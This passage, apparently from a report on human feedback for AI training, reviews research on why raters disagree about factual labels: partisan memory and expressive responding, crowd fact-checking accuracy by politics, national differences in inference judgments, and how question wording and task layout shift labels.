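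Hennessey and colleagues propose that false memories make a protest seem more extreme and so reduce support for it. They estimated this effect at .04 points on a five-point scale of support, on which the two groups differed by 1.29 points. Correlational data cannot establish that causal order, but even if it is right, false memories account for very little of the difference in support.

The study used only a liberal protest, so it can't show whether liberals would do the same to a conservative one. The researchers expect they would, citing a meta-analysis that found partisan bias about equally strong among liberals and conservatives (correlations of .235 and .255). Some direct evidence comes from Calvillo, Harris and Hawkins, who found that people on both sides made memory errors about the 2021 attack on the US Capitol, according to PsyPost's *Both Democrats and Republicans misremember events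 surrounding the capital riot*.

### Separating memory from a readiness to say yes

People can report events that never happened because they remember badly or because they say yes on weak evidence. Signal detection theory separates these causes by comparing hits (yes answers about real events) with false alarms (yes answers about events that never happened).

Suppose two groups watch a film and answer questions about twenty events, half of them real. Both groups say yes to 80 percent of the real events. Group A also says yes to 30 percent of the false ones, and group B to 10 percent. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the two standard measures are:

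sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(.80) is about 0.84, z(.30) is about −0.52 and z(.10) is about −1.28. Sensitivity measures how well a group tells real events from false ones. The criterion measures how much evidence the group needs before saying yes, and it is negative when the group says yes readily.

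| | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity | Criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | .80 | .30 | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Group B | .80 | .10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |

Although the two groups have equal hit rates, group A is both quicker to say yes and, by the formulas' measure of sensitivity, worse at telling real events from false ones. If group B kept its sensitivity and relaxed its criterion until it had 30 percent false alarms, as group A does, its hit rate would rise to about 95 percent. Group A says yes to more false events than group B but to no more of the real ones.

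Hennessey and colleagues did not do this analysis, and their design would not support it for the events that matter most. The film showed no broken windows, so nobody could score a hit by reporting them, and noticing a pink hat is a different task from noticing vandalism. An experimenter would need a second version of the film that includes real vandalism.

Even then, the measures would not show why the groups differ. A viewer who expects or wants to find vandalism will need less evidence to report it. A viewer who remembers the march perfectly but invents a few broken windows to discredit it adds false alarms without adding hits, which lowers the measured sensitivity. The researchers concede that they cannot rule out such answers. In *Filling in the Gaps*, Armaly and Enders (2023) set out to distinguish false political memories from false beliefs and expressive answers, which requires separate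 questions.

### Expectations and loyalties

Honest people with good memories can still disagree if they start from different expectations. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. In the hypothetical protest video, a woman turns back while a banner hides the door. Suppose two raters agree that this is twice as likely if the protesters blocked her as if they didn't, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. One rater thought beforehand that there was a 50 percent chance of blocking at a protest like this, and now thinks 67 percent. The other started at 20 percent and now thinks 33 percent. They treated the evidence identically, but if the form allows only "blocked" or "not blocked," they give opposite answers.

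Clearer footage would lead the two raters to the same label. If the footage were twenty times as likely with blocking as without it, they would put the probability of blocking at 95 and 83 percent.

In motivated reasoning, viewers' wishes affect how much weight they give the evidence. Raters who sympathize with the protesters might decide that the woman's turning back proves nothing, though they would have treated it as significant if they had opposed the protesters. Better footage helps less in this case because they can find a reason to discount that too, and they may not realize they are doing so.

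*Expressive Survey Responding* (2022), a review by Ariel Malka and Mark Adelman, describes work by Bisgaard in which partisans often accepted economic news that was awkward for their side but changed their view of whether the government was responsible for the economy. Similarly, raters could agree that the door was shut, but some could blame the police for it. Their factual labels would then match, but their preferences between two summaries would still differ.

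The protest experiment cannot separate motive from expectation, because viewers who were told of an abortion protest may also have thought of blockades at abortion clinics. Granot and colleagues came closer to separating the two with a film of a brawl between members of two groups, but people might honestly expect members of their own group to behave better.

A cleaner test would be to ask viewers what they expect before the film starts, then check whether people with equal expectations still split by loyalty. None of the video studies did this. Motivated reasoning plausibly explains their results, but the studies do not show that it explains more of them than ordinary differences in expectation do. The two are also hard to separate over a lifetime, because someone who avoids unflattering news about his own side will come to hold sincere, favorable expectations of it.

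### Answers that people do not believe

Researchers can detect insincerity most easily with a question that nobody could honestly get wrong. In January 2017, Donald Trump's press secretary said that Trump's inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever, although photographs showed a much bigger crowd at Barack Obama's in 2009. Within days, Schaffner and Luks (2017), in *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, showed photographs of the two crowds to 1,388 American adults.

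Half of the respondents had to say which photograph came from which inauguration. Among Trump voters, 41 percent matched the photographs incorrectly, compared with 8 percent of Hillary Clinton's voters and 21 percent of nonvoters. Someone who had never seen the pictures could make this mistake honestly by guessing that his own candidate drew the bigger crowd. The other half only had to say which photograph had more people in it, and 15 percent of Trump voters chose the emptier one, compared with 2 percent of Clinton voters and 3 percent of nonvoters.

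Carelessness probably accounts for the 2 or 3 percent, so about 12 or 13 percent of Trump voters seem to have given an answer they could see was false. *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump* (Ross and Levy, 2023) repeated the study more than two years after the inauguration and found the same effect, though smaller. The result establishes that expressive responding happens. It also puts a rough limit on how common it was in this case, because 85 percent of Trump voters gave the correct answer even though it didn't help their side.

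Most disputed facts are not visible in a photograph, so researchers have tried paying for correct answers. If people misreport their beliefs because nothing is at stake, a reward should make them stop. The next table combines figures from Malka and Adelman's review with figures from a later experiment by the political scientist Matthew Graham, reported in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025). The studies measure the gap in different units, so only the last column can be compared across them, and only roughly.

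| Study and topic | Gap without payment | Gap with payment | Share removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior and colleagues, economic facts, first study | 12.9 | 8.1 | 37% |
| Prior and colleagues, economic facts, second study, president not mentioned | 9.9 | 3.8 | 62% |
| Bullock and colleagues, mildly partisan facts, first study | 11.8 | 5.3 | 55% |
| Bullock and colleagues, mildly partisan facts, second study | 14.5 | 5.8 | 60% |
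| Bullock and colleagues, unemployment under Obama | 36.6 | 23.4 | 36% |
| Peterson and Iyengar, crime, climate and voter fraud | 32 | 23 to 26 | 19 to 28% |
| Peterson and Iyengar, Covid-19 | Up to 50 | No reduction | None |
| Graham, economic forecasts in 2025 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 14% |

Payment removed more than half of some small gaps on topics that few people fight about, but about a third or less on bitterly disputed topics and nothing on Covid-19. In Prior and colleagues' second study, payment no longer reduced the gap once the question mentioned that George W. Bush had been president at the time. Graham's reduction was not statistically significant, and the reductions in Prior and colleagues' first study and in the question about unemployment did not meet the usual standard for significance.

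Graham asked more than 2,800 people to predict economic statistics that the government had not yet released, and offered some of them two dollars for the right number. Unlike in a quiz on known facts, they could not look up the answer. Those offered money took longer and looked up more information, but the gap between Republicans and Democrats was almost as large as among those who weren't.

Payment may shrink the partisan gap by discouraging honest guesses as well as lies, so the reduction doesn't measure how much people lied. When Bullock and colleagues paid for "don't know" as well as for correct answers, about half the answers were "don't know", and the gap fell from 14.5 to 2.8. Many of these people had perhaps been guessing honestly in line with their party, and stopped when they were paid to admit ignorance. Paying for correct answers also did not make answers more accurate in that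 study, which is odd if people had been hiding the truth. Graham and Yair, in *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, report a similar pattern for sorting statements into facts and opinions, a task quite close to a rater's.

The partisan gap that remains among paid participants may not be wholly sincere either. A dollar is a small incentive compared with the satisfaction of standing up for one's side, and some participants may give the answer they think the researcher wants. Still, most of a partisan gap is probably sincere on topics where feelings run high, and other methods also support this. Garrett, Bond and Nisbet surveyed the same Americans eight times during and after the 2020 election, and CCPP's *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?*, from a research center at Northwestern University, reports that people largely did believe the false claims they endorsed.

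These experiments all studied Americans answering surveys, often about matters they had never examined. A rater has the item in front of her, so she should have to guess less. She may also be more careful if she fears losing work over answers that others reject, but that fear could equally lead her to copy what she thinks is the majority view.

### Whether belief can change vision itself

None of this requires a protester's cause to change what the door looks like. The psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued in *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016) that no experiment had shown beliefs or desires changing vision itself, though many had appeared to. In one well-known line of research, people wearing a heavy backpack judged a hill to be steeper. But when Frank Durgin and colleagues told participants that the backpack held equipment for measuring their muscles, the effect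 disappeared. Participants who weren't given that explanation had apparently guessed what the experimenter expected.

Firestone and Scholl think that other results of this kind reflect what happens before or after seeing rather than seeing itself. People may see the same thing but judge it differently, or remember it differently afterward. They may also attend to different things, which Firestone and Scholl compare to moving one's eyes because it changes what reaches the visual system but not how that system works. Critics, including the psychologist Gary Lupyan, reply that attention is one of the main ways knowledge and goals shape seeing, so excluding it comes close to making Firestone and Scholl right by definition.

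The video studies do not help decide whether such raters see differently, remember differently or take sides. Granot and colleagues measured attention and judgment, and Hennessey and colleagues collected reports after the film had ended. Sommers's comparison of video with written accounts suggests that much of the gap has little to do with eyesight. The skeptics may well be right about vision, and "saw" in the title *They Saw a Protest* may be too literal.

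Whether culture changes what raters see matters less for human feedback than it might seem, because a factual label is a report, and two raters who see exactly the same thing can still report it differently. If vision is the same for everyone, though, there is more hope that raters will agree, because they have the same evidence and can in principle go back to it.

### What a disputed label tells a developer

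If raters looked at different parts of the film, their contradictory labels may each accurately describe what they watched. For example, one rater may have watched the main door and another the side door. A majority vote would then discard what the outvoted raters saw. Asking everyone to watch one person closely may not resolve the disagreement, because in Granot and colleagues' studies close watching was associated with more disagreement about that person.

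A rater who mislabels an event because they misremember the film can correct the label if they are able to replay it. Two raters may also agree on what happened but have different thresholds for calling it "blocked". In that case neither has made an error, and the developer learns something about how people use the word.

When the footage is unclear, a label reflects the rater's expectations as well as the evidence. Suppose ten raters all began by thinking "blocked" was 50 percent likely and ended at 67 percent. All ten would answer "blocked," and the developer would see a unanimous panel, even though each rater thought the label had a one in three chance of being wrong. Adding more raters with the same expectation doesn't help, because their labels repeat the same starting assumption.

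Motivated reasoning is harder to notice because the rater is sincere and may be confident. Her labels could be excellent on most items but wrong in a consistent direction on the few that involve her own side, so checking her overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. Checking agreement among raters who share her loyalties would not reveal it either.

An expressive label is the only kind that does not report what the rater believes. Raters may give such labels more often when their answer counts for less. Malka and Adelman describe an experiment by Robbett and Matthews that paid participants for correct answers to political questions. Some answered alone, while others voted in a group and earned the money only if the majority was right. The partisan gap was about 5 points among those who answered alone and about 13 points among those who voted. A rater whose label will go into a majority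 vote is in much the same position as those voters, since an insincere answer rarely changes the result and she loses almost nothing by giving one.

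## Raters' politics and nationality in judgments of what is true

In most of the video studies, researchers could show that groups reported different events but not which group was right. Fact-checking gives researchers something closer to an answer key, because professionals have already investigated each claim and published a verdict. It also resembles the work of a rater who has to decide whether a sentence in a model's answer is true.

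### Telling true political statements from false ones

In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020) had about 600 American crowdworkers judge 180 statements by politicians. They took 120 from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact and 60 from the Australian site RMIT ABC Fact Check. Each set had equal numbers of statements from its country's two main parties and at each level of truth. One statement, which PolitiFact had rated mostly true, was a 2014 claim by Rick Scott, then governor of Florida, that his state ranked first in the nation for access to free prekindergarten.

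Each worker judged nine of the statements, plus one obviously true and one obviously false item that served as a check. Workers saw the statement, the speaker's name and the year, and had to supply a link to evidence. They used a search engine that hid the fact-checkers' pages. Ten workers judged each statement on each of three scales: one with three levels, one with six levels from "lie" to "true", and a slider from 0 to 100.

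The choice of scale made little difference. On all three, workers agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance) between 0.07 and 0.13. The average of ten answers separated true from false well once the researchers merged PolitiFact's six levels into two, but it could not reliably separate neighboring levels such as "half true" and "mostly true". Majority vote did worse than averaging and tended to overrate false statements.

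The researchers gave each worker a discernment score to find out who judged best. The score is how highly the worker rated true statements minus how highly they rated false ones, relative to other workers.

| Question about politics | Discernment, all statements | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political views | Liberals 0.245, conservatives −0.208 | 0.03 |
| A wall on the southern US border | Opponents 0.173, supporters −0.377 | 0.002 |
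| More environmental regulation | No significant difference | |
| Party | No significant difference | 0.315 |

Workers' political views predicted how well they told true from false, but their stated party did not (p = 0.315). If party made no difference, chance would produce gaps between parties at least as large as those observed about 31 percent of the time.

The researchers explain this by contrasting an explicit stance, the party, with an implicit orientation that the other questions bring out. But one of those questions asks people outright how liberal or conservative they are, which is hardly implicit. A more ordinary explanation is that party may simply be a cruder measure. Only 22.5 percent of the workers chose the Republican Party but 36.5 percent supported the wall, so at least 14 percent supported it without calling themselves Republicans. If those workers had low discernment,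 the wall question would identify them when the party question did not.

The split may also be partly due to chance. The researchers did not test whether the two measures differ, and finding a significant result on only one of them does not show that they do. The plausible range for the gap between liberals and conservatives was 0.03 to 0.88, so the real gap could be tiny.

A discernment score can also fail to reflect partisanship. Suppose a group of raters gives true statements an average of 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 and false statements an average of 2. The raters then become partisan, adding a point to every statement by their own party and subtracting a point from every statement by the other. If each party made half of the true statements and half of the false ones, the averages remain 4 and 2, so discernment stays the same even though every label has changed. A nonsignificant party difference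 in discernment (p = 0.315) is therefore compatible with a strong party effect on the labels.

There is some evidence that workers are more tolerant of statements from their own party. *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2021) attributes this finding to the 2020 study and a related one.

### Which biases survived a second experiment

Draws, La Barbera and colleagues tested directly for this tilt in *The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks* (2022). They began with existing judgments of the same 180 statements by 200 other American workers. They converted all verdicts to a scale of −1 (false), 0 and 1 (true), then calculated each worker's error by subtracting the fact-checkers' verdict from the worker's. A positive error means the worker thought a statement truer than the fact-checkers did.

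Workers overestimated truth by 0.32 on average, and Republicans and very conservative workers overestimated it more than others did. Wall supporters also overestimated more, but 78 percent of them were Republicans. Workers tended to overestimate their own side's statements slightly more than the other side's. Because they overestimated both, the average worker judged the other side's statements more accurately.

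Searching a dataset for patterns turns up a few that are due to chance, so Draws and colleagues turned their findings into seven hypotheses and registered them before collecting new judgments from 302 workers. Because there were seven tests, they required a p-value below 0.007 instead of the usual 0.05.

| Hypothesis | Result in the new experiment |
| --- | --- |
| Workers overestimate truth in general | Supported: average error of 0.33 |
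| Workers overestimate statements by speakers they like | Supported: correlation of 0.25 |
| More confident workers make larger errors | Supported |
| Workers who trust politics more are less accurate | No evidence (p = 0.020) |
| Workers who reason more reflectively are more accurate | No evidence (p = 0.152) |
| Workers who believe more strongly in science are more accurate | Opposite result (p = 0.003) |
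| Errors depend on whether the worker's party matches the speaker's | No evidence (p = 0.112) |

The link between belief in science and larger errors looks fragile, because it appeared only when the analysis also accounted for the other traits. On its own, belief in science had no noticeable relationship with accuracy. The researchers suggest that employers might prioritize workers with moderate belief in science, but the result seems too weak to support this.

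An effect of liking the speaker appeared where the party effect did not. A Democrat may dislike a particular Democratic senator, and a worker's opinion of the person may matter more than the party label. But the correlation doesn't show which came first, since a worker may like a speaker more after reading a claim she believes. The researchers recommend hiding the speaker's name where possible, which would also show whether the name was causing the errors.

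The data were too noisy to rule out an effect of party on truth labels. Of the 2,742 people who started the task, 75 percent gave up and another 14 percent failed a quality check. In *Crowdsourced Fact-checking*, La Barbera, Maddalena and colleagues (2024) calculated that the pooled judgments sorted statements into true and false with an accuracy of 0.580, where guessing would give about 0.5. Judgments this close to chance can hide a real difference between groups. Soprano's doctoral thesis, *In Crowd Veritas* (2023, revised 2025), describes the same experiment, so it is not a second confirmation.

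La Barbera and colleagues then redesigned the task. They recruited 200 American workers through Prolific, a platform with a better reputation for data quality, dropped some of the questionnaires and chose newer statements. They also led workers through reading, searching and rating one step at a time. Accuracy rose to 0.817. Because they made all these changes together, the study cannot show which one helped, but it does show that lay raters' low accuracy can be improved.

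With better data, a party difference in accuracy appeared. Accuracy was 0.758 for Democrats, 0.761 for independents and 0.654 for Republicans. All three groups did worse than the whole crowd, which the researchers take as a sign that diversity matters. But group size could explain much of this. Ten workers judged each statement, and on average only about two of them were Republicans. If the researchers pooled answers within each party, the Republican figure came from averaging far fewer answers per statement.

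### Small crowds against professional fact-checkers

If individual raters are noisy and groups of raters lean in different directions, a developer could recruit equal numbers from each side and average their answers. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for possible fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article. The crowd of 1,128 Americans from Mechanical Turk saw only the headline and opening lines, though half of them also saw the publisher's web domain.

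The professionals often disagreed with one another. All three chose the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for 49.3 percent of the articles, and each chose a different one for 8.7 percent. The average correlation between their ratings was 0.62 overall and 0.56 for political articles.

Allen and colleagues compared those figures with the correlation between a politically balanced crowd and the average of the three fact-checkers. The correlation was 0.58 with eight raters who saw the publisher, which was not significantly lower than 0.62. It was 0.66 with 22 raters, which was significantly higher. At the rates the study paid, ten ratings cost about 90 cents per article.

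This comparison flatters the crowd somewhat. An average of three people is less noisy than one person, so it is easier to correlate with. If the fact-checkers were interchangeable, a fourth one of the same quality would have this correlation with the average of the other three:

0.62 / √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) ≈ 0.72

By that standard, 22 lay raters come close to a professional but do not overtake one.

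Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, scored crowds and journalists against a single journalist whose ratings they had set aside. When lay raters only read the article, about eight of them did as well as one journalist, but even 54 did not do as well as two. So a small crowd can stand in for one journalist, but adding people doesn't keep improving its judgments, because averaging removes only the errors that raters don't share.

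Crowds seem to do worse with breaking news. Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) found in *Moderating with the Mob* that ordinary users could not effectively identify false and misleading news in real time, compared with professionals. Machine learning models that used their ratings also fell short, according to the New York University center that ran the study (CSMaP, *Can ordinary users effectively fact check fake news in real time*). Resnick and colleagues used many of the same articles, but their raters saw them one to four months after publication, when more evidence was probably available.

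Political balance mattered less than one might expect in Allen and colleagues' study. Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, but a crowd of 26 Democrats did not do significantly better than a politically balanced crowd of 26. Balance may still help with trust. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which 70 percent of Republicans thought fact-checkers were biased, and a balanced crowd is harder to accuse of leaning left.

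That distrust also complicates the measure of accuracy in all of these studies, which is agreement with professionals. If the professionals lean left, liberal raters will look more accurate than they are. Resnick and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out, since their journalists agreed more with liberal raters than with conservative ones. But Allen and colleagues found that Republicans also agreed less with fact-checkers on nonpolitical articles, where a political lean should matter less. Bias among fact-checkers therefore probably doesn't account for the whole gap, although neither sample was nationally representative.

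Averaging the ratings of a balanced crowd cancels partisan errors only if the two sides err by similar amounts in opposite directions. If an article deserves a 6 on a seven-point scale, and one side rates it 6 and the other 2, the average is 4. Allen and colleagues studied the United States, where the two parties are roughly equal in size, and they warn that elsewhere a majority could certify falsehoods about a minority. They also assigned articles to raters at random. Volunteers who choose what to rate, as on Twitter's Birdwatch (now Community Notes), could more easily organize a campaign to skew the ratings.

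### Whether looking for evidence narrows the gap

Resnick and colleagues ran their experiment mainly to test whether raters agree more when they must consult outside evidence. They recruited liberals, moderates and conservatives and had 18 of each rate how misleading each of 368 articles was, from 1 to 7. A random third only read the article. Another third also searched for evidence and submitted the best link. The rest did not search but looked at up to four links submitted by those who had, including the most popular link among liberals and the most popular among conservatives.

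| | Article only | Own search | Other people's links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberal–conservative correlation, all articles | .82 | .88 | .90 |
| Political articles flagged by Facebook | .69 | .81 | .79 |
| Nonpolitical articles flagged by Facebook | .90 | .93 | .98 |
| Popular articles from mainstream and low-quality sites | .83 | .83 | .85 |
| Raters needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
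| Raters needed to match three journalists | More than 54 | 15.2 | More than 54 |

The correlations compare each article's average rating from liberals with its average rating from conservatives. Evidence brought the two groups' ratings closer, most of all for the flagged political articles, but made hardly any difference for the popular ones.

Correlation does not fully measure a partisan gap. If conservatives had rated every article two points more misleading than liberals did, the correlation would still have been perfect. The figures show only that the two sides came to rank the articles more similarly.

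The correlation could also have risen because individual raters became more careful, without the two sides moving any closer. A rough calculation can separate these effects. If a is the agreement between two single raters, the reliability of an average of 18 raters is:

18a / (1 + 17a)

In the three conditions, a was .42, .46 and .51, which gives reliabilities of about .93, .94 and .95. Dividing the correlations for all articles by these reliabilities gives .88, .93 and .95. Most of the improvement remains, so reduced noise explains only a small part of it.

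Dropout is unlikely to be the main reason liberals and conservatives agreed more in some groups than in others. The harder task of searching may have driven away careless workers, since only 28 percent of those assigned to it passed the qualification stage, compared with about 41 percent of those assigned to read the article alone. But agreement was highest in the group that looked at other people's links, where 39 percent passed.

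Raters given the same links can all be misled by the same page. This hardly mattered in small groups, but in larger groups, raters who had searched for themselves agreed better with journalists, probably because their errors were more varied and averaged out. Raters with shared links agreed more with each other, so choosing between the two methods by agreement among raters would have led to slightly worse labels.

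Searching online can also make people less accurate. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*, found that searching for false news increased belief in it, mainly among people whose search engines returned low-quality information. In an experiment with 3,006 people and recently published stories, those encouraged to search were 19 percent more likely to rate false claims as true, according to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*. Aslett and colleagues also found that searching increased belief in true news from low-quality sources, so it seems to have made stories from such sources more believable whether or not they were true.

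These results don't contradict those of Resnick and colleagues, who used older articles, screened their workers with quizzes and averaged many answers. But asking raters to look up a claim probably helps only if good evidence exists and the search engine finds it. If the search returns a dozen copies of the same false story, raters from both camps may agree on the wrong answer.

### One sentence read in two countries

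In the studies so far, all the lay raters were in the United States. Raters in different countries can also disagree about what follows from a sentence. In natural language inference, a standard task for language models, a rater decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. According to *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026), Huang and Yang found in 2023 that annotators from the United States and India judged culture-related items of this kind differently.

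A hypothetical pair shows how this can happen without anyone making a mistake:

- **Premise:** The driver kept to the left side of the road all the way home.
- **Hypothesis:** The driver was breaking the law.

Two raters disagree about whether a hypothesis follows from a premise because the premise doesn't name the country and each rater assumes their own. The rater in Ohio says the hypothesis follows, because Americans drive on the right, while the rater in Jaipur says the premise contradicts it, because Indians drive on the left.

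The two raters are answering different questions, because one assumes American traffic law and the other assumes Indian traffic law. Both reason correctly from the premise and the law they assume. If the premise were set in Jaipur, the rater from Ohio would change his answer once he knew the local rule.

Whether "neither" is the correct label depends on the instructions. By strict logic, both raters are wrong, because the premise alone neither implies nor contradicts the hypothesis. But instructions for such tasks often ask what a reader would normally infer, and people infer a great deal from what they take for granted. A developer who gives no instruction on this point and recruits only Americans will get near-unanimous labels, with no sign that raters from other countries might label the same items differently.

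Nationality can also matter just because people know more about their own country. One Australian statement in the fact-checking studies was Tony Abbott's claim that scrapping the carbon tax would leave every household $550 a year better off. An Australian may be better placed to judge this claim, though its truth doesn't depend on where the rater lives. The studies recruited no raters in Australia, so they can't show whether Australians would have done better. American workers in Draws and colleagues' experiment overestimated the truthfulness of statements by the Australian Labor Party far more than those by the Liberal Party (0.51 against 0.08). But there were only 30 statements from each party, so the difference may be due more to the particular claims than to any opinion of Australian politics.

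### Three reasons for contradictory truth labels

When one group of raters labels a claim "true" and another labels it "false", one group may be wrong, both may be right about different contexts, or there may not be enough evidence to decide. A developer should treat these cases differently.

| Situation | Example | What would resolve it | Suitable label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One group is wrong | Which of two photographs shows the bigger crowd | Looking at the photographs | One answer for everyone |
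| Both are right about different contexts | Whether driving on the left is illegal | Naming the country | One answer for each country |
| The evidence is insufficient | Whether protesters stopped a woman behind a banner | Better footage, if it exists | "Cannot tell" |

Resnick and colleagues describe a truth judgment as a sum:

judgment = truth + group offset + rater noise

The group offset is the difference between a group's average judgment and the truth, and it can come from ideology or a lack of expertise. Averaging within a group removes the noise but leaves the offset. The formula works well when one group is wrong. It does not fit the driver example, because it assumes a single truth for each item and the truth in that example depends on the country. The formula would treat at least one of two correct answers as biased.

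A developer can test whether missing context explains a disagreement by adding the context and asking both groups again. Raters in Ohio and Jaipur should both accept that driving on the left is legal in India and illegal in the United States. Adding context would not reconcile people who disagree about which photograph shows more people. Developers can use this test to avoid excusing plain errors as cultural differences.

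Insufficient evidence is harder to recognize because raters seldom report it. Resnick and colleagues let raters say that they did not have enough information, but lay raters did so less than 3 percent of the time. One of the four journalists did so for 54 articles, or about 15 percent. Lay raters probably guessed in many of these cases, perhaps in line with their politics.

Disagreement among experts is a useful warning sign. In Allen and colleagues' study, when the crowd rated one true article and one that was not, it rated the true one higher about nine times out of ten if the three fact-checkers had been unanimous about the articles, but only about three times out of four if they had not. But experts can also disagree because they apply different standards, so their disagreement doesn't prove that the evidence is lacking.

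Balanced recruitment can't replace this kind of diagnosis. If half the raters come from Ohio and half from Jaipur, and they rate the claim that driving on the left is illegal on a scale from false to true, the average will be "half true", which is wrong in both places. A reward model trained on the average can't recover either correct answer.

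## How the wording of the question changes the factual label

Raters in Ohio and Jaipur disagree about driving on the left because the question omits the country. Even when a question includes everything a rater needs, the label can change depending on whether the question asks about a fact or about breaking a rule based on that fact. Suppose an apartment building bans large dogs. A developer could show raters a photograph of a dog and ask whether it is large, or also show them the ban and ask whether the dog breaks it. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that raters often answer two such questions differently, although logically the answers should match.

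### Spotting a large dog and enforcing a ban on one

The researchers wrote four fictional codes of rules, each with three forbidden features.

| Setting | Any one of these features breaks the code |
| --- | --- |
| Clothing in an office or school | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
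| Dogs in an apartment building | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance |
| Comments on an online forum | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language |

The researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments for each setting, and 20 raters judged every item in each condition. In the descriptive condition, raters said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code. The researchers then applied the code themselves, and they counted a violation if a rater had said yes to any feature. In the normative condition, raters read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

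Raters found fewer violations when they judged the code directly. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. They also reported 11 of the 12 features less often.

Balagopalan and colleagues then tested each item separately. With 20 raters per condition, a difference of 13 against 5 is significant, while 10 against 7 is not. The share of items with significantly different labels ranged from 3.5 percent for comments to 37.8 percent for meals. It rose to 63.3 percent for contested meals, those where at least 20 percent of the descriptive labels disagreed.

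The evidence for comments is much weaker. A test at the usual 5 percent level can flag up to 5 percent of items by chance, so the 3.5 percent of comments flagged could be chance. Contested comments weren't more affected either, since the figure for uncontested comments was 4.9 percent and the figure for contested ones must therefore have been below 3.5 percent. The average gap for comments was statistically reliable but small. This weaker result matters because raters who train language models mostly judge text.

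Accumulated errors may explain part of the gap. If raters wrongly say yes to 5 percent of questions about absent features, three such questions produce a false violation about 14 percent of the time (1 − 0.95³), while a rater who judges the code answers only one question about violation. These errors don't explain why raters in the normative condition also reported individual features less often. In that condition the features served as reasons for the judgment, so someone who had just said that a dog is allowed would contradict herself by marking it as large. When the researchers had raters judge the features first on part of the data, they found no significant difference in violations.

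### Whether the raters only lacked context

Raters who read a dress code also learn that the clothes are for an office or school, so they may reasonably have a stricter or looser idea of "high skin exposure" than someone who imagines a party. The researchers therefore added a third condition, in which raters learned about the setting but did not see the code. For clothing, they were told that the purpose was to decide whether the clothes could be worn in an office or school.

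Even when descriptive raters knew the setting, their labels differed from those of raters who judged the code. The added context made no significant difference to the descriptive labels for meals and dogs. For comments, it widened the gap, and the share of items with significantly different labels rose from about 4 to 10 percent. Knowledge of the setting therefore can't be the main reason the two groups' labels differ.

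But raters in this third condition still didn't know that a "yes" would count as a violation. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that raters who judge a code give the benefit of the doubt, because a wrong finding could harm someone. A simple decision rule shows how this could work. A rater should say yes when her probability that the feature is present exceeds

F / (F + M)

where F is the cost of wrongly saying yes and M is the cost of wrongly saying no. If the two errors are equally bad, she needs to be more than 50 percent sure. If a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, she needs to be more than 67 percent sure. A rater who is 60 percent sure that a dog is large would then call it large but say that it doesn't break the ban, even though she sees the same dog both times. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

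The researchers varied the question but did not compare raters by politics, worldview or nationality, so the experiment can't show whether some cultural groups give more benefit of the doubt than others. All the raters were Mechanical Turk workers in the United States or Canada. The researchers also recruited raters for the conditions in successive batches instead of assigning each person at random. This makes the design weaker than that of the protest experiment, although it is hard to see why the batches alone would lead to fewer reported violations in all four settings.

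The finding affects how to read the protest experiment, because its viewers were mock jurors who knew what was at stake when they reported blocking. Viewers without a verdict to reach might have reported more or less blocking, and the gap between groups might have been larger or smaller.

### What classifiers learned from the two kinds of label

Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on the labels from each condition, then tested them on new items. They counted a prediction as correct if it matched the judgment of raters who had read the code. Classifiers trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and predicted too many violations. The loss was comparable to adding 20 to 40 percent label noise or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the training data. For comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5 percent, compared with 2.1 percent from switching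 to a larger model, though results in that setting varied a lot between training runs.

This test favors normative labels by design. A developer who only wanted to find photographs of large dogs could reasonably use the descriptive ones. Problems arise when a team collects labels for one purpose and uses them for another. If raters mark sentences as "misleading" and the team later penalizes every answer that contains one, the penalties may be harsher than those raters would have thought fair.

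### Definitions and screen layouts

Even the layout of a task can change the labels. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 American raters to five layouts of a task with the same 3,000 tweets and definitions. Raters who saw all the options on one screen labeled 26.8 percent of tweets as hate speech. Those who judged all their tweets for hate speech first, and then for offensive language, labeled 33.5 percent as hate speech. If two groups of raters had used different forms, a developer comparing them could mistake a difference of this size for a cultural one.

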